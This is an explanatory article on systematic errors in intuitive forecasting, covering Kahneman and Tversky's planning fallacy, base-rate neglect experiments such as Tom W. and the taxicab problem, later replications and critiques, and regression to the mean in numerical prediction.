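# Systematic errors in intuitive forecasts and in expert estimates of project time and cost

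## What Kahneman and Tversky claimed about intuitive forecasts

An intuitive forecast is a prediction made by judgement rather than by formula, such as an editor's guess at how many copies a novel will sell or a builder's guess at the month a school will open. Most forecasts involve some judgement. Even when a computer model produces the final figure, somebody chose the variables and starting values.

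In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued that intuitive forecasts have systematic errors. People pay too little attention to what happened in similar cases, make predictions that are too extreme for the evidence, and are too sure of the result. Kahneman and Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for the form these errors take in schedules and budgets, where people expect a task to go better than similar tasks have gone, even though they know how those went.

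The planning fallacy is now a standard explanation for projects that finish late and over budget, but there are others. A contractor may quote low to win the job, a client may change the design halfway through, and some projects are just unlucky.

### The 1977 report

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) brought the claims together in a technical report for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The agency was funding research on decision-making because military decisions often depend on an expert's educated guess. A journal published the text in 1979, and a lightly reworded version, *Intuitive prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1982), appeared as a chapter of the book *Judgment under Uncertainty*.

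The report is more a proposal for better practice than a set of new findings. Much of its psychology comes from a paper published four years earlier, *On the Psychology of Prediction*, in which Kahneman and Tversky (1973) described a series of experiments on how people predict. They argued that people predict by representativeness, judging how likely an outcome is by how well it resembles the evidence. Resemblance does not depend on the quality of the evidence, so a glowing description of a company suggests high profits just as strongly when it comes from a stranger as when it comes from a careful auditor.

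### Information about the case and information about its class

Kahneman and Tversky divided a forecaster's knowledge into singular information, which is evidence about the particular case, and distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For someone forecasting the sales of a new novel, the author, the style and the plot are singular information, and the sales of novels in general are distributional information.

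Information is distributional because of what it describes, regardless of when the forecaster receives it. This differs from a prior probability, which is what one believed before the latest evidence came in. If an editor reads a manuscript before looking up the sales tables, the tables are still distributional information.

Kahneman and Tversky claimed that people rely on the particulars of a case even when these are scanty and unreliable, and even when distributional information, a record of similar cases, is available. They called this "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction". The claim does not apply to questions with almost no such record, and their examples of these were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. They also thought that anything that makes a case look unique will make the error worse, including detailed knowledge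 of the case and deep involvement in it. If so, the people who know a project best are especially prone to the error.

Kahneman and Tversky illustrate overly extreme forecasts with an editor who has just read a manuscript and liked it more than all but 5% of recent books of its type. If asked to forecast its sales, the editor will probably place the book in the top 5%, giving its sales the same rank as the impression it made, despite knowing that book sales are hard to predict. If the editor's impressions had no relation to sales, the best forecast for every book would be the average for its type. If they predicted sales perfectly, the top 5% would be right. Real editors' impressions predict sales with some accuracy, but not perfectly, so the forecast for this book should fall between the average and the top 5%.

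The editor has ignored predictability, which is how closely forecasts of a given kind follow outcomes. Statisticians usually measure it by the correlation between the two. A forecaster's confidence should also depend on predictability. A publisher might give a 98% chance that a textbook will sell between 3,000 and 25,000 copies. Over many such ranges, only about 2% of the true values should fall outside, but Kahneman and Tversky reported that typically more than 25% did.

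Kahneman and Tversky said that, under standard assumptions, the range for one book should be √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for all books of its class, where r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. At a correlation of 0.40, the range for one book is 92% as wide, so even moderately accurate forecasts narrow it by only 8%. Many of their students found this hard to accept.

Kahneman and Tversky attributed both extreme forecasts and narrow ranges to the same cause, which is that intuition takes too little account of how predictable the outcome is. The neglect of similar cases fits this explanation, because the record of those cases deserves more weight when the details of the case at hand are less useful for prediction.

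Kahneman and Tversky made an exception for highly repetitive work, where they did not expect overconfidence. Weather forecasters, who make the same kind of forecast every day and soon learn the result, had given temperature ranges that contained the actual temperature about as often as they should. A manager who completes one large project every few years has far fewer chances to learn from results.

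### How far to move a forecast towards the average

A regressive prediction is one that the forecaster has moved from the first impression towards the class average. In the simplest case the rule for moving it is a straight line:

forecast = class average + b × (estimate − class average)

Here b = correlation × (spread of outcomes ÷ spread of estimates), where the correlation is between estimates and outcomes, and the spread is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values scatter around their average. Of all straight-line rules, this one has the smallest average squared error.

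When estimates are as spread out as outcomes, the ratio of spreads is 1 and b equals the correlation. This is true of the editor's forecasts, because matching sales ranks to impression ranks makes them vary as much as real sales do. Kahneman and Tversky likewise advised forecasters to multiply the distance between the estimate and the class average by the correlation, provided the original estimate was non-regressive.

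The condition matters. If each estimate is instead the truth plus an independent error, like a reading from a noisy instrument, the estimates are more spread out than the outcomes. Let T be the spread of the true values and E the spread of the estimates. Because the error is independent of the truth, the covariance of estimate and truth is T², and the correlation is T² ÷ (T × E), or T ÷ E. The ratio of spreads in the formula for b is also T ÷ E, so b is the correlation squared.

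Test theorists call this quantity reliability, the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares (2024), in *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective*, treat it as the proportion of variance that a regression explains, which for straight-line relations is the squared correlation. The same identity holds in medical or educational trials run at several sites. *The Geometry of Informativeness* (2026) proves that when one pulls a site's noisy result towards the average of all sites, the weight that result should get equals its reliability.

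An example shows how much the spread of the estimates matters. Suppose a council is building a school. Similar schools took 20 months on average, with a standard deviation of 6 months, and the planner's past estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with actual durations. The planner estimates that this school will take 12 months.

- If the planner's estimates also have a standard deviation of 6 months, b is 0.5 and the forecast is 20 + 0.5 × (12 − 20) = 16 months.
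- If they are truth plus independent error, a correlation of 0.5 means that their standard deviation is 12 months. Then b is 0.25 and the forecast is 18 months.
- If their standard deviation is only 3 months, b is 1 and the 12 months can stand. This planner has already allowed for uncertainty, and shrinking the estimate again would be a mistake.

The formula also assumes that a planner's estimates centre on the class average, so it corrects for extremeness but not for a general lean towards optimism. If this planner's past estimates averaged 15 months for schools that took 20, the new estimate of 12 months should be compared with 15, not 20. With b at 0.5, the forecast becomes 20 + 0.5 × (12 − 15) = 18.5 months.

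Kahneman and Tversky conceded that, as an expert may object, regressive forecasts are cautious and will hardly ever identify an exceptional case. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly declaring many other cases exceptional, which in most situations does more harm than good. The correction keeps cases within one class in the same order, so an editor who only wants to know which of two similar manuscripts to buy does not need it, but an editor deciding how many copies to print does.

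### Why plans leave out delays

Forecasts that are too extreme are too high for cases that look good and too low for cases that look bad. In the planning fallacy, people err in one direction, by underestimating time and cost. Kahneman and Tversky explained this one-sided error by looking at how people make plans.

A planner usually works through the parts of the job and the difficulties that seem likely, which Kahneman and Tversky called the "internal approach". A building will be finished on time only if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike, the weather is good and so on. Each disruption is unlikely, so the planner leaves it out of the plan. Suppose there are twenty independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The planner is right to expect that any given hazard won't happen, but a schedule that assumes none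 of them will happen has about a 64% chance of being wrong.

Real hazards are seldom independent. A port strike, for example, can delay both the steel and the glass. When hazards tend to occur together, a project has a better than 36% chance of avoiding them all, but the projects that are hit have longer delays on average. If the total delay is the sum of the separate delays, its average is the same whether or not the hazards are independent.

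Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, had already argued that people overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen, and had linked this error to planning. They cited an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between two bets. One was on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time, which has a 48% chance. The other was on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. A significant majority preferred the seven draws. The difference in odds is small, but the preference fits their argument. They attributed it to anchoring, meaning that people start from the 90% and do not come down far enough.

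Anchoring is also why Kahneman and Tversky expected safety margins to fall short. A planner who adds a margin starts from the figure in the plan and adjusts upward, and people who adjust from a starting figure tend to stop too soon. In their best illustration, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. The median guess was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for students who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upward from the result, but not nearly enough. A schedule that adds up the listed tasks is also an unfinished calculation, and the margin is the upward adjustment. However, a five-second estimate is very different from a month of planning, and Kahneman and Tversky offered no figures on the margins that real planners add.

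Their alternative was the "external approach", in which the forecaster asks how long such projects usually take instead of trying to imagine how this plan might fail. Changing the question can be enough to prompt it. Someone asked what a new product will cost to develop will break the job into components, while someone asked by what percentage the cost will exceed the budget is more likely to think of other products and their overruns.

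The two approaches later became known as the inside view and the outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used "inside view" for forecasts anchored on plans and scenarios. Project researchers have since based a method called reference class forecasting on the outside view, which *From Nobel Prize to project management* defines as knowledge of actual performance in a class of comparable projects.

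Kahneman traced the distinction to his work on a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision-making in Israel. Kahneman and Lovallo dated the episode to 1976, in a passage quoted in the forum post *kahnemans planning anecdote*. After about a year's work, Kahneman asked the team members to write down how long they still needed to complete a draft. Their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken between seven and ten years, and rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway, and the book took eight years.

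Oddly, the expert had also written down about two years. When Kahneman (2007) told the story in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, an audience member suggested that the expert was being tactful. Kahneman rejected this, and everybody had written down an estimate before any discussion, which counts somewhat against tact. Kahneman also admitted in the talk to having told the story so often that the memory might be of the story and not of the event. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman called the forecast's accuracy a fluke that should not count as evidence for the outside view. The episode still illustrates how a person can know the relevant record and make a forecast without consulting it.

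### What the evidence amounted to in 1977

Kahneman and Tversky claimed that experts make the same errors as everyone else. In support, they cited one work each on stockbrokers, electrical engineers, intelligence analysts and physicians. The work on intelligence analysts is a management book. Only the work on engineers, which covered repair times at power stations, directly concerns estimates of how long a job will take. They called the lateness of scientists and writers notorious but cited no study of it.

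Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking sometimes lies behind the planning fallacy, but maintained that the fallacy often occurs even when planners are penalized for underestimating time or cost. This claim matters because penalties should correct underestimates made to win approval, but should do much less if the cause is how planners think. Kahneman and Tversky gave no reference for it. Their 1973 paper has evidence that several errors persisted when participants were paid for accuracy, but none of the tasks involved planning. Participants judged how often words begin with a certain letter and which of two hospitals records more days with mostly male births.

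Kahneman and Tversky compared errors of intuition to visual illusions, which stay compelling even to people who know about them. They therefore expected little from warnings and proposed procedures instead, including a five-step one for correcting a best guess. They had tried these procedures and found them workable, but said that nobody had evaluated them systematically.

Later research therefore had to find out whether each error appears when people forecast things they know something about, and not only in puzzles that psychologists design. It also had to find out whether professional estimators make the same errors, or whether practice and feedback protect them as they seem to protect weather forecasters. The hardest question is whether the errors explain overruns. A project can cost twice its estimate because the planner misjudged it, because someone wanted the figure low, or because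 the client ended up building something else, and the final accounts look much the same in all three cases.

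## Experiments on base rates

The claim that people pay too little attention to similar cases rests largely on experiments about base rates. A base rate is how frequent an outcome is in the group a case belongs to, such as the share of a city's taxis that are green or of a council's building projects that finish late. In a typical experiment, psychologists give participants a base rate and some evidence about one member of the group, then ask how probable an outcome is. Because the psychologists choose the numbers, they can often calculate how much weight the base rate deserves and compare it with the weight participants give it.

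### Tom W.

In their 1973 paper, Kahneman and Tversky used a sketch of a student called Tom W., describing him as intelligent but uncreative, tidy, a dull writer with a taste for corny puns and science fiction, and not very interested in other people. A group of 69 people, who never saw the sketch, estimated the percentage of American graduate students in each of nine fields. Another 65 people ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Kahneman and Tversky told this third group that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in high school, using projective tests, in which people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots.

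The rankings by likelihood were almost the same as the rankings by similarity, with a correlation of .97. Their correlation with the estimated base rates was −.65, which was negative because the sketch happened to suit small fields. The first group estimated that 7% of graduate students were in computer science and 20% in humanities and education, yet more than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science.

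That ranking could be justified. With about three students in humanities and education for every one in computer science, computer science is still the better guess if the sketch fits its students more than three times as often. But the psychology students relied on the sketch even though they had little confidence in it. When Kahneman and Tversky asked how often predictions from projective tests would name the right field, the median answer was 23%. Going by the first group's estimates, always naming the largest field would be right about 20% of the time, so the students thought the tests were barely more accurate than that.

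Kahneman and Tversky then varied how much participants should trust the evidence. Participants read five sketches of ninth-grade boys. One group heard that students like themselves predicted the right field from such sketches about 55% of the time, and another group heard 27%. People who expect less accuracy should rank the fields closer to the base rates, but the 27% group did not. The average correlation between a participant's rankings and the base rates was .16 in the 27% group and .13 in the 55% group, which is no real difference. The 27% group was less confident, giving their first choice a 56% chance of being right, compared with 70% in the 55% group, but 56% is still about twice the success rate they had heard.

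The participants could use base rates when they had no other useful information. When they knew only that a boy called Don had been in the study and was now a graduate student, their rankings had a correlation of .74 with the base rates.

### Engineers and lawyers

A person can give the base rate some weight without changing the order in which they rank the fields. Kahneman and Tversky's next experiment asked for probabilities instead of rankings. They told 85 students that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each person described was an engineer.

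Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for combining a base rate with evidence, determines how far apart the two groups should be. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The prior odds come from the pool, and are 70/30 for one group and 30/70 for the other. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the description would fit a random engineer than a random lawyer. Nobody knows this number for a given description, but it is the same for both pools, so it cancels when one group's odds are divided by the other's:

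(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 49/9 ≈ 5.44

For every description, participants told that the sample included 70 engineers should therefore give odds that the person is an engineer 5.44 times as high as participants told that it included 30.

| Answer with 30 engineers in the pool | Answer that Bayes' rule requires with 70 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 38% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 80% | 96% |
| 95% | 99% |

The average answers were 50% with 30 engineers in the pool and 55% with 70. The difference was statistically significant, but under Bayes' rule it should have been much larger unless the descriptions were very strong evidence. When a description almost settles the question, as in the last row of the table, the pool should make little difference, so a small average gap isn't proof that people neglected the base rate.

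The clearest evidence comes from a description that did not help distinguish engineers from lawyers. Dick was 30, married without children, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. This fits both professions equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that Dick is an engineer should equal the base rate, which was 30% for one group and 70% for the other. The median answer was 50% in both groups. The same participants correctly answered 30% and 70% when Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man drawn from the pool and gave no description, so they knew how to use the base rate but neglected it when given an uninformative description.

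Kahneman and Tversky explained these results by representativeness. Dick resembles an engineer about as much as a lawyer, so subjects gave a 50% probability that he was an engineer, whatever the proportion of engineers in the pool. Kahneman and Tversky thought extreme base rates would probably have some effect, and so would base rates for outcomes that have no stereotype, such as winning a fellowship.

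### Whether people believed the draw

The make-up of a pool is evidence about a described person only if the description was drawn at random from that pool. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) pointed out in *Presentation and Content* that Kahneman and Tversky's participants had only the experimenters' word that this was so. In fact, the experimenters had written the descriptions to match a stereotype, or deliberately to match none. Outside the laboratory, people are often right to ignore a base rate because the case they are judging was not drawn at random. For example, the professions of all men in the country are a poor guide to the profession of a man at a dean's birthday party, because the dean's guests are not a random sample of those men.

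Gigerenzer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 97 students at the University of Constance. About half of them read the original story. The others saw ten sheets of paper marked E for engineer or L for lawyer, in the right proportions, watched the experimenter fold them and drop them into an urn, and then drew one themselves. (Every sheet in an urn carried the same description, so that all the students would judge the same people.)

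With the original story, answers in the 70% group were on average 9.8 points higher than in the 30% group. When students drew the sheet themselves, the gap was 17.3 points. For Dick's description, it grew from 1.2 points with the story to 17.8 with the draw. Doubt about the draw, or not thinking about it, therefore seems to explain a good part of the neglect of base rates. It doesn't explain all of it, since the gap for Dick should have been 40 points among students who found his description uninformative.

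Their other experiment used football. Students were told how many of its 34 matches a German team had won in a season and the half-time score of one match from that season, then estimated the probability that the team had won that match. Here the base rate had more effect than the half-time score. It moved the median answers by up to 45 percentage points, compared with up to 35 for the score, and the answers fitted Bayes' rule well. The students again had only the experimenters' word that the matches were selected at random, so visible sampling can't be the whole explanation. Gigerenzer and colleagues thought familiarity explained the difference, because football fans revise their expectations at half-time every week.

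The students gave too little weight to the half-time score, which is the opposite of neglecting base rates. Their answers implied that teams that go on to win are twice as likely to be one goal ahead at half-time as teams that don't. For a team that had won 10 of its 34 matches and was one goal ahead at half-time, this gives about a 45% chance of winning. In a real season of 306 matches, the ratio was about 3, which gives 56%.

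### Taxicabs and the relevance of a base rate

Tversky and Kahneman's taxicab problem is the other famous test. A taxi was involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In that city, 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness says that the taxi was blue, and a court has established that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Participants estimate the probability that the taxi was blue. Many people answer 80%. The correct answer is 41%, because multiplying the prior odds of 15/85 by the likelihood ratio of 80/20 gives posterior odds of about 0.71.

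Representativeness does not easily explain this answer, since there is no personality to compare with a stereotype. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1980) offered a more general explanation, that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the more relevant information dominate. The mix of taxi colours in the city seems incidental, while the witness is describing this particular taxi. In a series of problems that varied apparent relevance, Bar-Hillel found that people combine base rates with other information when the two seem equally relevant. If this is right, a planner who thinks that other projects have little to do with the present one will ignore their record, however reliable it is.

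A base rate can seem more relevant if it has a causal link to the outcome. The share of taxis that are green doesn't show how often green taxis have accidents, so there is some reason to distrust it. Tversky and Kahneman therefore also used a version in which the base rate concerned drivers involved in hit-and-run accidents. Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, compared the two versions and found practically no difference between them. Kopp collected the data in 1988 for a thesis that Gigerenzer and Hell supervised. All 48 participants worked through both versions among twelve similar problems, which may have made the difference in wording less noticeable. Still, the result counts against the idea that a causal base rate reliably prevents base-rate neglect.

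Wording can strongly affect people's answers even when the numbers stay the same. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, gave online participants the same problem in two forms. In one, a computer picked urn A (80% green balls) with a probability of 25% or urn B (20% green balls) with a probability of 75%, then drew a green ball. In the other, 25% of a city's taxis were green, and a witness who was right 80% of the time reported a green one. The probability that the ball came from urn A, or that the taxi was green, is 57%, and participants earned a bonus for answering within five percentage points of it.

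In the urn version, many people answered 25%, the base rate, and others answered 80% or 50%. In the taxi version, many more answered 80%, the witness's accuracy, and almost no one answered 50%. When the same people did both, much of the change came from individuals who gave the base rate for the urns and the witness's accuracy for the taxis.

The average answer for the urns was 52%, close to 57%, but hardly anyone had given an answer near it. Kopp's averages can mislead in the same way. After one ball from an urn, the average answers were between 38% and 44%, and the correct average was 38%. After three balls of the same colour, the correct average rose to 88%, but the average answers stayed between 36% and 41%. The participants had looked accurate after one ball because the correct answer happened to be near what they would have said anyway. For taxis, the average answers after one witness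 were between 60% and 77%, far above the correct 38%.

Bordalo and colleagues attribute these patterns to attention. People focus on whichever feature stands out, such as the drawing of an urn or the witness's statement, and use only the number attached to it. In their view, representativeness is a by-product of this habit and not a separate rule of thought. Their explanation covers more cases than representativeness does, including those in which people ignore the evidence. However, it lacks a full theory of what makes a feature prominent, and Bordalo and colleagues instead measure what people attended to. That makes it harder to predict what planners will notice when they have a thick file on one project and a thin one on past projects.

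### Counts instead of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that the difficulty comes from percentages. People have always learned about the world one case at a time and have used percentages only recently. In the usual form of one of their examples, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without it. The question is how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer.

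The same information is much easier to handle as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8%.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students in Salzburg who did not know Bayes' theorem. They counted an answer as Bayesian only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. When the problems gave percentages, 16% of answers were Bayesian, or 28% in a shorter version that required less arithmetic. When the problems gave counts, 46% were Bayesian, or 50% in the shorter version.

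The large improvement doesn't mean that people had learned to give base rates their proper weight. Counts of cases as they occur already reflect the base rate. There are only 8 true positives because cancer is rare, so a doctor who remembers those 8 and the 95 false positives can forget that 10 in 1,000 have cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage made this point and called neglect of base rates perfectly rational under these conditions. Similarly, if nine of a dozen past schools whose plans looked as good as the present one had opened late, a builder could make a forecast from those two numbers without knowing how often schools in general open late.

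Even in the best version, half of the answers were wrong, and small changes can undo the benefit. Bordalo and colleagues found that when the question did not mention the alternative, many people multiplied the base rate by the likelihood and stopped there. With the numbers from their taxi problem, this would give 20% instead of the correct 57%.

Kopp found that frequencies did not make answers more accurate overall. They tended to raise answers to the taxi problem, which moved them further from the correct value with one witness and closer to it with three. However, Kopp used relative frequencies, such as how often something happens in a long series, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had predicted that these would be no easier than probabilities. Counts of actual cases do help, because they remove most of the arithmetic.

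### How much neglect there is

Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that psychologists had been "oversold" on the idea that people ignore base rates, which was the textbook view by the 1990s. Koehler argued that people almost always use base rates, to a degree that depends on the structure of the task and how they picture it. Koehler also objected to judging people's answers against Bayes' rule, because few real tasks fit its simple version well enough to have one correct answer.

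Both descriptions fit the experiment with engineers and lawyers. The pool had a real effect of 5 points on the answers, so people did use it. For Dick, it should have changed the answers by 40 points, but it didn't change the median at all. The disagreement is partly over whether "neglect" means giving something no weight or too little. In the commentary *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?*, Thomsen and Borgida (1996) found Koehler's critique persuasive but thought it might go too far, and they wanted to keep both laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' rule as a standard. Koehler's reply to the commentators, *Issues for the next generation of base rate research*, reported general agreement that simple conclusions about a base-rate fallacy were not appropriate and that researchers should look for the conditions under which people give base rates more or less weight.

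Later work suggests that base-rate neglect varies as much between people as between tasks. Most earlier problems had used very low base rates and very accurate evidence, as in the cancer example. In *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, Stengård, Juslin and colleagues (2022) tested a much wider range of values and fitted a model to each participant separately. They found neglect across this range, but one group of participants almost entirely ignored the base rate and the other almost entirely took it into account.

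The people who ignored base rates behaved as if they were adding up pieces of information, each with its own weight, and the others came close to Bayes' rule. Stengård and colleagues found little support for models in which people use heuristics (mental shortcuts) such as representativeness. This weakens the case for representativeness as the explanation for number problems, but less so for problems like Tom W.'s, where people can compare a vivid description with a stereotype.

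People may also discount beliefs that they supplied themselves. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, asked participants to draw a bar chart of how probable they thought each proportion of red chips in a bag was, before they had seen any chips. The participants then saw five chips, four of them red, and drew the chart again. Most people gave their first chart little or no weight when they drew the second. In two further experiments, participants were told what to expect of the bag, and they made more use of this information, though still less than they should have.

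A guess about the contents of an unknown bag is weak evidence, so ignoring it is a small error. The more useful finding is that a base rate influenced people more when it was stated than when they had to estimate it themselves. People planning a project usually have to estimate it.

### The registered replication

These studies all vary the 1973 experiments, and for a long time nobody repeated the whole set. Chan and Feldman (2024) set out to do so in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, a registered report, in which reviewers judge the study plan before the researchers collect data. The plan called for 800 participants from an online recruitment platform, each of whom would take part in all seven original studies. The editor, Rahal (2024), accepted the plan in principle in May 2024 in a recommendation titled *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*.

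One reviewer disliked this design because practice on one problem could change the answers to the next. The same reviewer noted that people on such platforms have taken part in many studies. Participants in the reviewer's own sample had completed an average of 2,194 previous studies, and some had presumably seen puzzles of this kind before. Another reviewer sensibly suggested a separate analysis of the answers each person gave to the first study they saw.

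Chan and Feldman do not appear to have published final results as of December 2026. The results section of their 2024 manuscript uses random data from survey software to show what the analysis would look like, so its numbers are not findings.

### Base rates that people learn for themselves

Experts can also neglect base rates. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite a 1982 report in which 95 out of 100 physicians estimated the chance of cancer after a positive test at between 70% and 80%, when it was about 8%. But those physicians were working from percentages given in a written problem. A physician who has followed up hundreds of positive tests might do better from memory, much as the students did with football.

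Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged in 1973 that their participants made only a few judgements each and never learned the outcomes. In other experiments, people who predict the same kind of event many times and see the result each time come to predict each outcome as often as it occurs. They have learned the base rate, but they would be right more often if they always predicted the most common outcome. If a light is red 70% of the time, people who guess red on 70% of trials will be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% if they always guessed red. Koehler also concluded that base rates have more influence when people learn them through experience.

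This seems to favour professional estimators, who have experience of their own, though on large projects they see results rarely and late. Researchers have separately and directly tested whether people use their own history when they predict how long a task will take.

In nearly all these experiments, the psychologists define the group, supply the base rate and ask the question while the number is still in view. A planner has to think of looking for a base rate, decide which past projects are similar, and find out how they went. The experiments therefore measure how much weight people give to a base rate that is in front of them. A planner who never looks one up, or who knows one but doesn't think of it, like the curriculum expert in Kahneman's story, gives it no weight.

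## Experiments on numerical prediction and regression to the mean

The experiments on base rates asked people about categories, such as engineer or lawyer, but planners usually forecast numbers, such as months of work or millions of pounds. The numerical equivalent of neglecting the base rate is making a forecast too close to one's impression of the case and too far from the class average. Kahneman and Tversky looked for this error in 1973 by comparing two judgements people made from the same description, one about the description itself and one about a later outcome.

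### Evaluating a description and predicting an outcome

Suppose a counsellor has interviewed a new college student and describes the student as intelligent, self-confident, well-read, hard-working and inquisitive. A reader can evaluate how impressive this description is compared with the descriptions of other students in the class, or predict how the student's grades will compare with theirs at the end of the year. The counsellor may be wrong, and grades also depend on illness, the choice of courses and luck. As with the editor's manuscript, the prediction should therefore be closer to the middle than the evaluation.

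Kahneman and Tversky put the two questions to different groups. When the descriptions consisted of five adjectives, 38 people evaluated them and 36 predicted the students' ranks. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average standard deviation of a person's answers was 25.7 for evaluations and 24.0 for predictions. When the descriptions were paragraph-length reports, the figures were 22.2 for 37 evaluators and 21.4 for 63 predictors. Neither difference was statistically significant.

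Regressive prediction requires the spread of the predictions to equal the spread of the evaluations multiplied by the correlation between descriptions and grades. With a correlation of 0.5, which would be remarkably high for five adjectives, the predictors' standard deviation should have been about 13. Their actual standard deviation of 24.0 would be appropriate only if the correlation were about 0.93. The groups were small, but judging by the reported test statistic, the true difference between the groups' standard deviations was unlikely to be more than about 4 points, and a correlation of 0.5 requires a difference of 13.

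Beyth found the same thing in a 1972 master's thesis that Kahneman and Tversky summarized. Statistics students read seven paragraphs, each describing how a student teacher had handled one practice lesson. One group judged the quality of the lesson, another predicted how competent the teacher would be five years later, and a third did both. The predictions were about as extreme as the evaluations, even in the third group. Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *On the Study of Statistical Intuitions*, later warned that people who answer two versions of a question may guess what the experimenter is looking for and produce it. The third group's result is especially convincing because being asked both questions hinted that the answers should differ, and the students still gave much the same answer to both.

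### Grades predicted from three kinds of score

Kahneman and Tversky's next study used a stricter benchmark, plain conversion from one scale to another. Three groups saw the same ten percentile scores, each belonging to an imaginary student, and estimated each student's grade point average (usually on a scale from 0 to 4 in American colleges). The groups differed only in what they thought the scores measured.

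For the first group, the scores were the students' percentile ranks in grade average, so the group only had to turn each rank into a grade. The second group thought the scores came from a test of mental concentration. Students with good grades tended to do well on it, but the same person could get quite different scores depending on sleep and mood. The third group thought the scores came from a test of sense of humour, and read that it could not predict grades with high accuracy.

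| What the score measured | People | Rise in predicted grade per percentile point | Standard deviation of predictions | Average predicted grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average itself | 32 | .030 | .91 | 2.27 |
| Mental concentration | 37 | .029 | .87 | 2.35 |
| Sense of humour | 35 | .022 | .69 | 2.46 |

The concentration test was unreliable, so predictions based on it should have stayed closer to the average than those of people who were only converting ranks. The slopes of the two groups' predictions were practically the same.

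The humour group moderated its predictions, but not enough. Kahneman and Tversky compared the slope of its predictions with the first group's and calculated that the humour group was predicting as if humour and grades had a correlation of about .70, which is implausibly high for a test of writing funny captions. Still, the result counts partly against the simplest version of the claim, that people match their predictions to the evidence however poor it is.

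Kahneman and Tversky had expected the exception. In their account, people match their predictions to the evidence when the evidence and the outcome seem to express the same trait, and few people think of humour as an academic ability. But only the humour group read a plain warning about accuracy, so perhaps people can use information about predictability if someone states it plainly. The evidence on this is mixed, since a similar warning had not changed how people ranked fields of study for the ninth-grade boys.

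The last column of the table shows a different error, leniency, which makes forecasts too generous overall. The average predicted grade was higher when the evidence was worse. Only the difference between the humour and concentration groups was significant, but Kahneman and Tversky had seen the same leniency in many other studies.

### The officer selection board

The 1973 paper includes one study of professionals at work. Experienced officers on the Israeli army's selection board spent several days testing and observing candidates, then rated them on a seven-point scale. For the study, they also predicted the final grade each successful candidate would get in officer training school.

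Over more than 200 cases, the predicted grades had almost the same distribution as the actual grades. The officers predicted the two highest grades exactly as often as candidates earned them. The only obvious difference was that the officers predicted fewer failures than there were.

The forecasters all knew of research that put the correlation between their predictions and the results at only about .20 to .40. They should therefore have predicted a grade only 0.4 to 0.8 above average for a candidate who looked two grades better than average. Almost all their predictions on the seven-point scale would then have been at or next to the average.

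This study is better evidence about experts than any of the student experiments, because the officers were doing something close to their normal job and knew their own record. However, Kahneman and Tversky describe it in one paragraph and give no table. The officers may also have thought they were supposed to give grades in the usual proportions rather than minimize their errors.

### Praise, blame and learning from experience

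Regression to the mean is the tendency of an exceptional result to be followed by a more ordinary one, and it happens whenever results depend partly on luck. Suppose landings at a flight school score 60 on average, and the correlation between a pilot's consecutive scores is 0.3. The best forecast for the next landing is 66 after a score of 80, and 54 after a score of 40. A pilot who scores 80 has probably been lucky as well as skilful, and the luck won't carry over.

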